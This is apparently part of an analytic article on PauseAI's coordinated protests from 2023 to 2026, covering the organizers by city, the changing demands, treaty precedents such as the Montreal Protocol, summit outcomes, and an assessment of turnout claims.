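| Melbourne | 8 February 2025 | PauseAI Australia; Mark Brown, co-organizer | PauseAI Australia; Swan |
| Berlin | February 2025 | Henrik Jacobsen | *AI-Safety Protest Berlin* |
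| Brazzaville | February 2025 | Adeline Mianguila | Mianguila's event page |
| Copenhagen | February 2025 | No name on record; PauseAI Danmark sponsored the dinner | The host's invitation |
| Paris | February 2025 | No name on record; Pause IA is likeliest | PauseAI, for the listing |
| Victoria | February 2025 | No name on record | The hosts' event page |
| Oslo, Kristiansand, Trondheim, Stockholm, Brussels, Prague, Zürich, Milan | February 2025 | No name on record | PauseAI |
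| Kinshasa, N'Djaména | February 2025 | No name on record | PauseAI |

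## What the protesters demanded and how many came

The demands in PauseAI's central calls became milder between October 2023 and February 2025.

### October 2023: no superintelligence

In its first international call, PauseAI told policymakers not to let companies build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. It argued that governments should regulate AI and restrict hardware before training starts, because it is very hard to stop a new capability from spreading once it exists. PauseAI asked companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle. It assumed that many people in the industry were afraid of AI but caught in a race, so they might welcome a pause that applied to everyone. It also asked the guests at the Bletchley summit to put safety before economic growth.

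PauseAI's policy at the time was a pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. This is broader than a ban on superintelligence, since a company could go well past GPT-4 without building a superintelligence. But nobody can say in advance which training run would produce one, so the pause works as a ban with a wide safety margin. The October call left the GPT-4 threshold to PauseAI's standing proposal. *Global Pause AI Protest 10/21*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, had a simpler request, that each country's delegates put safety first and advocate a pause.

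PauseAI had little reason to expect the summit to agree. Its press release quoted Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's representative for the summit, who had said that pausing AI "would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls". PauseAI instead cited polls in which over 70% of people wanted to slow AI down and over 60% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. It blamed lobbying for the lack of such laws, saying that politicians were mostly meeting the heads of AI companies.

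### May 2024: the same text and a treaty

For the second protest day, PauseAI reused its October demands word for word, at least in an early draft of the call. The main change was in the reasons for protesting. PauseAI had written that average estimates of the chance of AI destroying humanity ranged from 14% to 40%, and it lowered the bottom of that range to 9%.

PauseAI's message to reporters that day was closer to its standing proposal. KQED reported that the group wanted a pause on models more powerful than ChatGPT, but not on routine AI products. According to Gordon, the protesters would accept further development if companies first allowed thorough safety evaluations of their models. That condition is much easier to meet than the mathematical guarantee of safety Meindertsma had wanted, and PauseAI doesn't seem to have explained how the two are compatible.

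In a statement about a treaty, Meindertsma said that only the "22 people inside that room in Seoul" had the power to stop the race. The treaty PauseAI wants would create an international AI safety agency to decide when companies could safely develop more powerful systems.

Some protesters had other grievances. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate who gave a speech in London, said that the way AI companies treated their workers and took other people's work to train their models showed that they could not be trusted. A freelance writer told Gordon that demand for her work had fallen sharply since ChatGPT appeared, although she was there mainly because she feared what later models might do.

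### February 2025: put safety on the agenda

By the time of the Paris summit, PauseAI was asking delegates to make safety the summit's focus. The summit's agenda covered public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance, and PauseAI complained that this left very little time for safety.

In Paris, PauseAI suggested that governments work on treaties to reduce serious and existential risks, plan international bodies to enforce them, and share advice on what each country could contribute. It mentioned a pause only when describing itself, and it no longer asked governments to forbid superintelligence. This was probably more because the summit was different than because PauseAI had changed its mind. Bletchley had been a safety summit, so PauseAI could argue there about how far governments should go, but in Paris it first had to get safety back on the agenda.

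Local protesters did not always follow the softer line. In London they demanded an "AI Pause Treaty", according to Valentine Jones.

### The argument from earlier treaties

PauseAI, a small volunteer group, defends its demand for a treaty as realistic because governments have done this before, in the Montreal Protocol and the Stockholm Convention. According to PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)*, the ozone layer has begun to recover since the Montreal Protocol, and the Stockholm Convention led to bans or severe restrictions on several pollutants, including PCBs and DDT.

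To get delegates to sign a treaty, PauseAI also wanted to require them to study AI safety before they arrived and to spend the first few days of the summit on lessons before negotiations began. The syllabus ranged from neural networks to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.

The Montreal Protocol is a good precedent in some respects. A few companies made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals, which made limits easier to enforce, and Meindertsma says the same of advanced AI chips. The ozone negotiations also started weakly, with the 1985 Vienna Convention, which set no binding limits. Governments agreed on limits in Montreal two years later. After Bletchley, PauseAI could reasonably hope that binding limits on AI would follow in a similar way.

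PauseAI's treaty is harder to get than the Montreal Protocol was because, by PauseAI's own account, countries are in a race. Manufacturers could replace the ozone-depleting chemicals with substitutes, and a country that gave them up did not become weaker than its neighbors. But a country that stops training powerful AI might become weaker than a rival that secretly continues.

Scientific opinion about AI is also more divided. By the time of the Montreal negotiations, scientists had measured a hole in the ozone layer. In May 2024, Gordon noted, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought AI might cause human extinction, while the third, Yann LeCun, firmly disagreed.

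The Stockholm Convention is an even weaker precedent because the United States, which PauseAI considers the most important country for a pause, signed it but never ratified it. Nuclear arms control is probably a closer comparison than either treaty, since it asks governments to limit something they see as a source of power. Meindertsma comes close to making this comparison when he likens AI chips to uranium enrichment equipment.

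The ozone comparison was still in use in November 2026. At a PauseAI march in London that month, a protester likened a worldwide ban on superintelligence to the ban on CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS.

### What the summits agreed

At Bletchley, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, agreed to a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that it was urgent to understand the risks better, but they did not forbid anything. PauseAI called the declaration an important first step but far from enough. The summit led to the meetings in Seoul and Paris, so PauseAI at least got more of the negotiations it had asked for.

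PauseAI worried beforehand that the Seoul summit would achieve little. KQED reported that Brazil's government had opted out, though Gordon lists Brazil among the countries where people protested. The governments did not agree on a treaty. Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, promising to define which risks would be intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This is somewhat like supporting a pause in principle, but each company sets its own limit, and no outside body can make it stop.

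PauseAI asked for less in Paris than it had before, and it did not get all of what it asked for. A draft of the summit's statement, leaked a few days before the meeting, contained very little on safety, according to Valentine Jones. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the final version.

PauseAI has come closest to success outside the summits, with its demand on companies. By February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause in principle, according to PauseAI (2026). PauseAI then organized a march in London to demand the same from other chief executives. It explained on the event page that a company would have to pause only if all the others did so at the same time, with independent auditors checking each company and country. A chief executive who agrees to this commits to very little, but the agreement could still help because governments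 would find it harder to argue that the industry would never accept a pause.

### Did a protest bring about the British summit?

PauseAI hints that its first protest helped bring about the Bletchley summit. It writes that its main goal was to persuade one government to organize a summit, and that Britain announced one "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest".

The interval is wrong. Britain announced the summit on 7 June 2023, about two weeks after the Brussels protest and less than three weeks after the earliest protest on PauseAI's list. Five weeks may be the time since the group was founded.

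The protests are unlikely to have caused the summit announcement. The seven people in Brussels were mainly addressing the European Union, and the first protest in Britain was even smaller. Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI UK, recalled in an interview with Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that he and Alistair Stewart were the only people there. The British prime minister had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in late May, and hundreds of AI scientists had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction a week before the announcement. Either event is a much better explanation. Governments were already becoming interested in a summit when PauseAI was asking for one.

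### How many cities and countries took part

PauseAI's lists of cities mostly show where protests were planned, and the lists sometimes differ. For October 2023, the sign-up list had seven cities in six countries. The press release had eight cities in eight countries, adding Berlin and Jerusalem but omitting Boston. Together the lists name nine cities.

For individual cities, there is direct evidence only from Ottawa and, almost certainly, San Francisco.

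Gordon reported protests in thirteen countries in May 2024 and named six: the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. That is the best figure for any of the three days because it comes from a journalist writing after the event. But she was in London, so she probably got the total from PauseAI. Reporters' firsthand accounts confirm only the protests in London and San Francisco.

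The February 2025 list was the longest, with eighteen cities in sixteen countries. Two of those cities, Zürich and Milan, are unconfirmed, and leaving them out gives sixteen cities in fourteen countries. Newspapers covered the protests in London and Melbourne. PauseAI later mentioned the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which supports the listing for Kinshasa. A protest in Kenya, if it happened, would add a seventeenth country.

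The number of countries may have grown from one protest day to the next, but it is a poor measure of turnout. PauseAI encourages even one-person protests, so protests in many cities could have drawn very few people in total.

### How many people came

Published crowd counts exist for only three of the protests held on the coordinated days. In May 2024, Gordon counted "20 or so" people in London and KQED counted about a dozen in San Francisco. In February 2025, Valentine Jones reported around 20 at the London protest. All three figures come from news reports rather than PauseAI, which makes them more trustworthy.

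There is no count for any city in October 2023. PauseAI predicted a record turnout, but earlier protests had been so small that the prediction is little help in estimating the numbers. There is also no count for the Paris street protest in February 2025, where a large turnout would have mattered most. Nobody has published a worldwide total for any of the three days, and multiplying the London figure by the number of cities would not give a reliable one, because London has usually had PauseAI's largest protests.

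The crowds were tiny compared with the support PauseAI found in polls. In a British poll that the Campaign for AI Safety reported just after the October 2023 protests, 60% of people backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Yet twenty people came out to ask for something similar in a city of about nine million. Politicians know that agreeing with a pollster takes much less commitment than spending a Monday outside a ministry.

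### Later turnout in London

London's protests became much larger after the coordinated days. PauseAI reported more than 300 people at the march of 28 February 2026, and Transformer estimated 300 at its peak. A volunteer quoted in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands", but no other count is close to that.

The next big march, on 21 November 2026, went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. The report closest to the event, *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, which the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı filed from London, put the crowd in the hundreds. CiudadCCS reported close to a thousand, and Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, wrote that around 1,000 people attended what PauseAI called its largest rally. Neither explains the source of its figure. The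 safest estimate is several hundred people, and perhaps as many as 1,000.

In *One year of PauseAI UK*, a post from the first half of 2026, PauseAI UK claimed that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. One way to test this is to start with the 20 people at the London protest in May 2024 and calculate the expected attendance at each later protest.

| London protest | Expected if attendance doubles every seven months | Reported |
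|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | 20 (starting point) | About 20 (Gordon) |
| 9 February 2025 | About 50 | About 20 (Valentine Jones) |
| 28 February 2026 | About 170 | More than 300 (PauseAI) |
| 21 November 2026 | About 400 | Hundreds (Anadolu Ajansı) to about 1,000 (Mills) |

The claim fits the whole period well, and if 1,000 people really came in November, attendance doubled in less than seven months on average. But attendance did not rise in the nine months between the first two protests, then increased about fifteenfold in a year.

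Part of that jump came from working with Pull the Plug, which campaigns against the harms of existing AI products. PauseAI UK said the two groups turned out in equal numbers, which would put PauseAI's share at about 150 people, close to the expected figure. The match may be luck, since four protests are too few to establish a trend.

In September 2026, two months before the November march, Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, after stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Miller told Foot that the group had grown exponentially for three years and that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". At most about 1,000 people marched in November, so only a small fraction of the new supporters can have taken part.

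PauseAI UK has imagined its protests growing until a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister agrees to negotiate a pause. One reader of the post questioned whether that would happen soon enough, because some forecasters expect AI to advance quickly. If attendance in London started at 1,000 in November 2026 and doubled every seven months, it would reach a million in late 2032. PauseAI UK's scenario combines steady growth with an AI catastrophe that suddenly brings the public out to protest.
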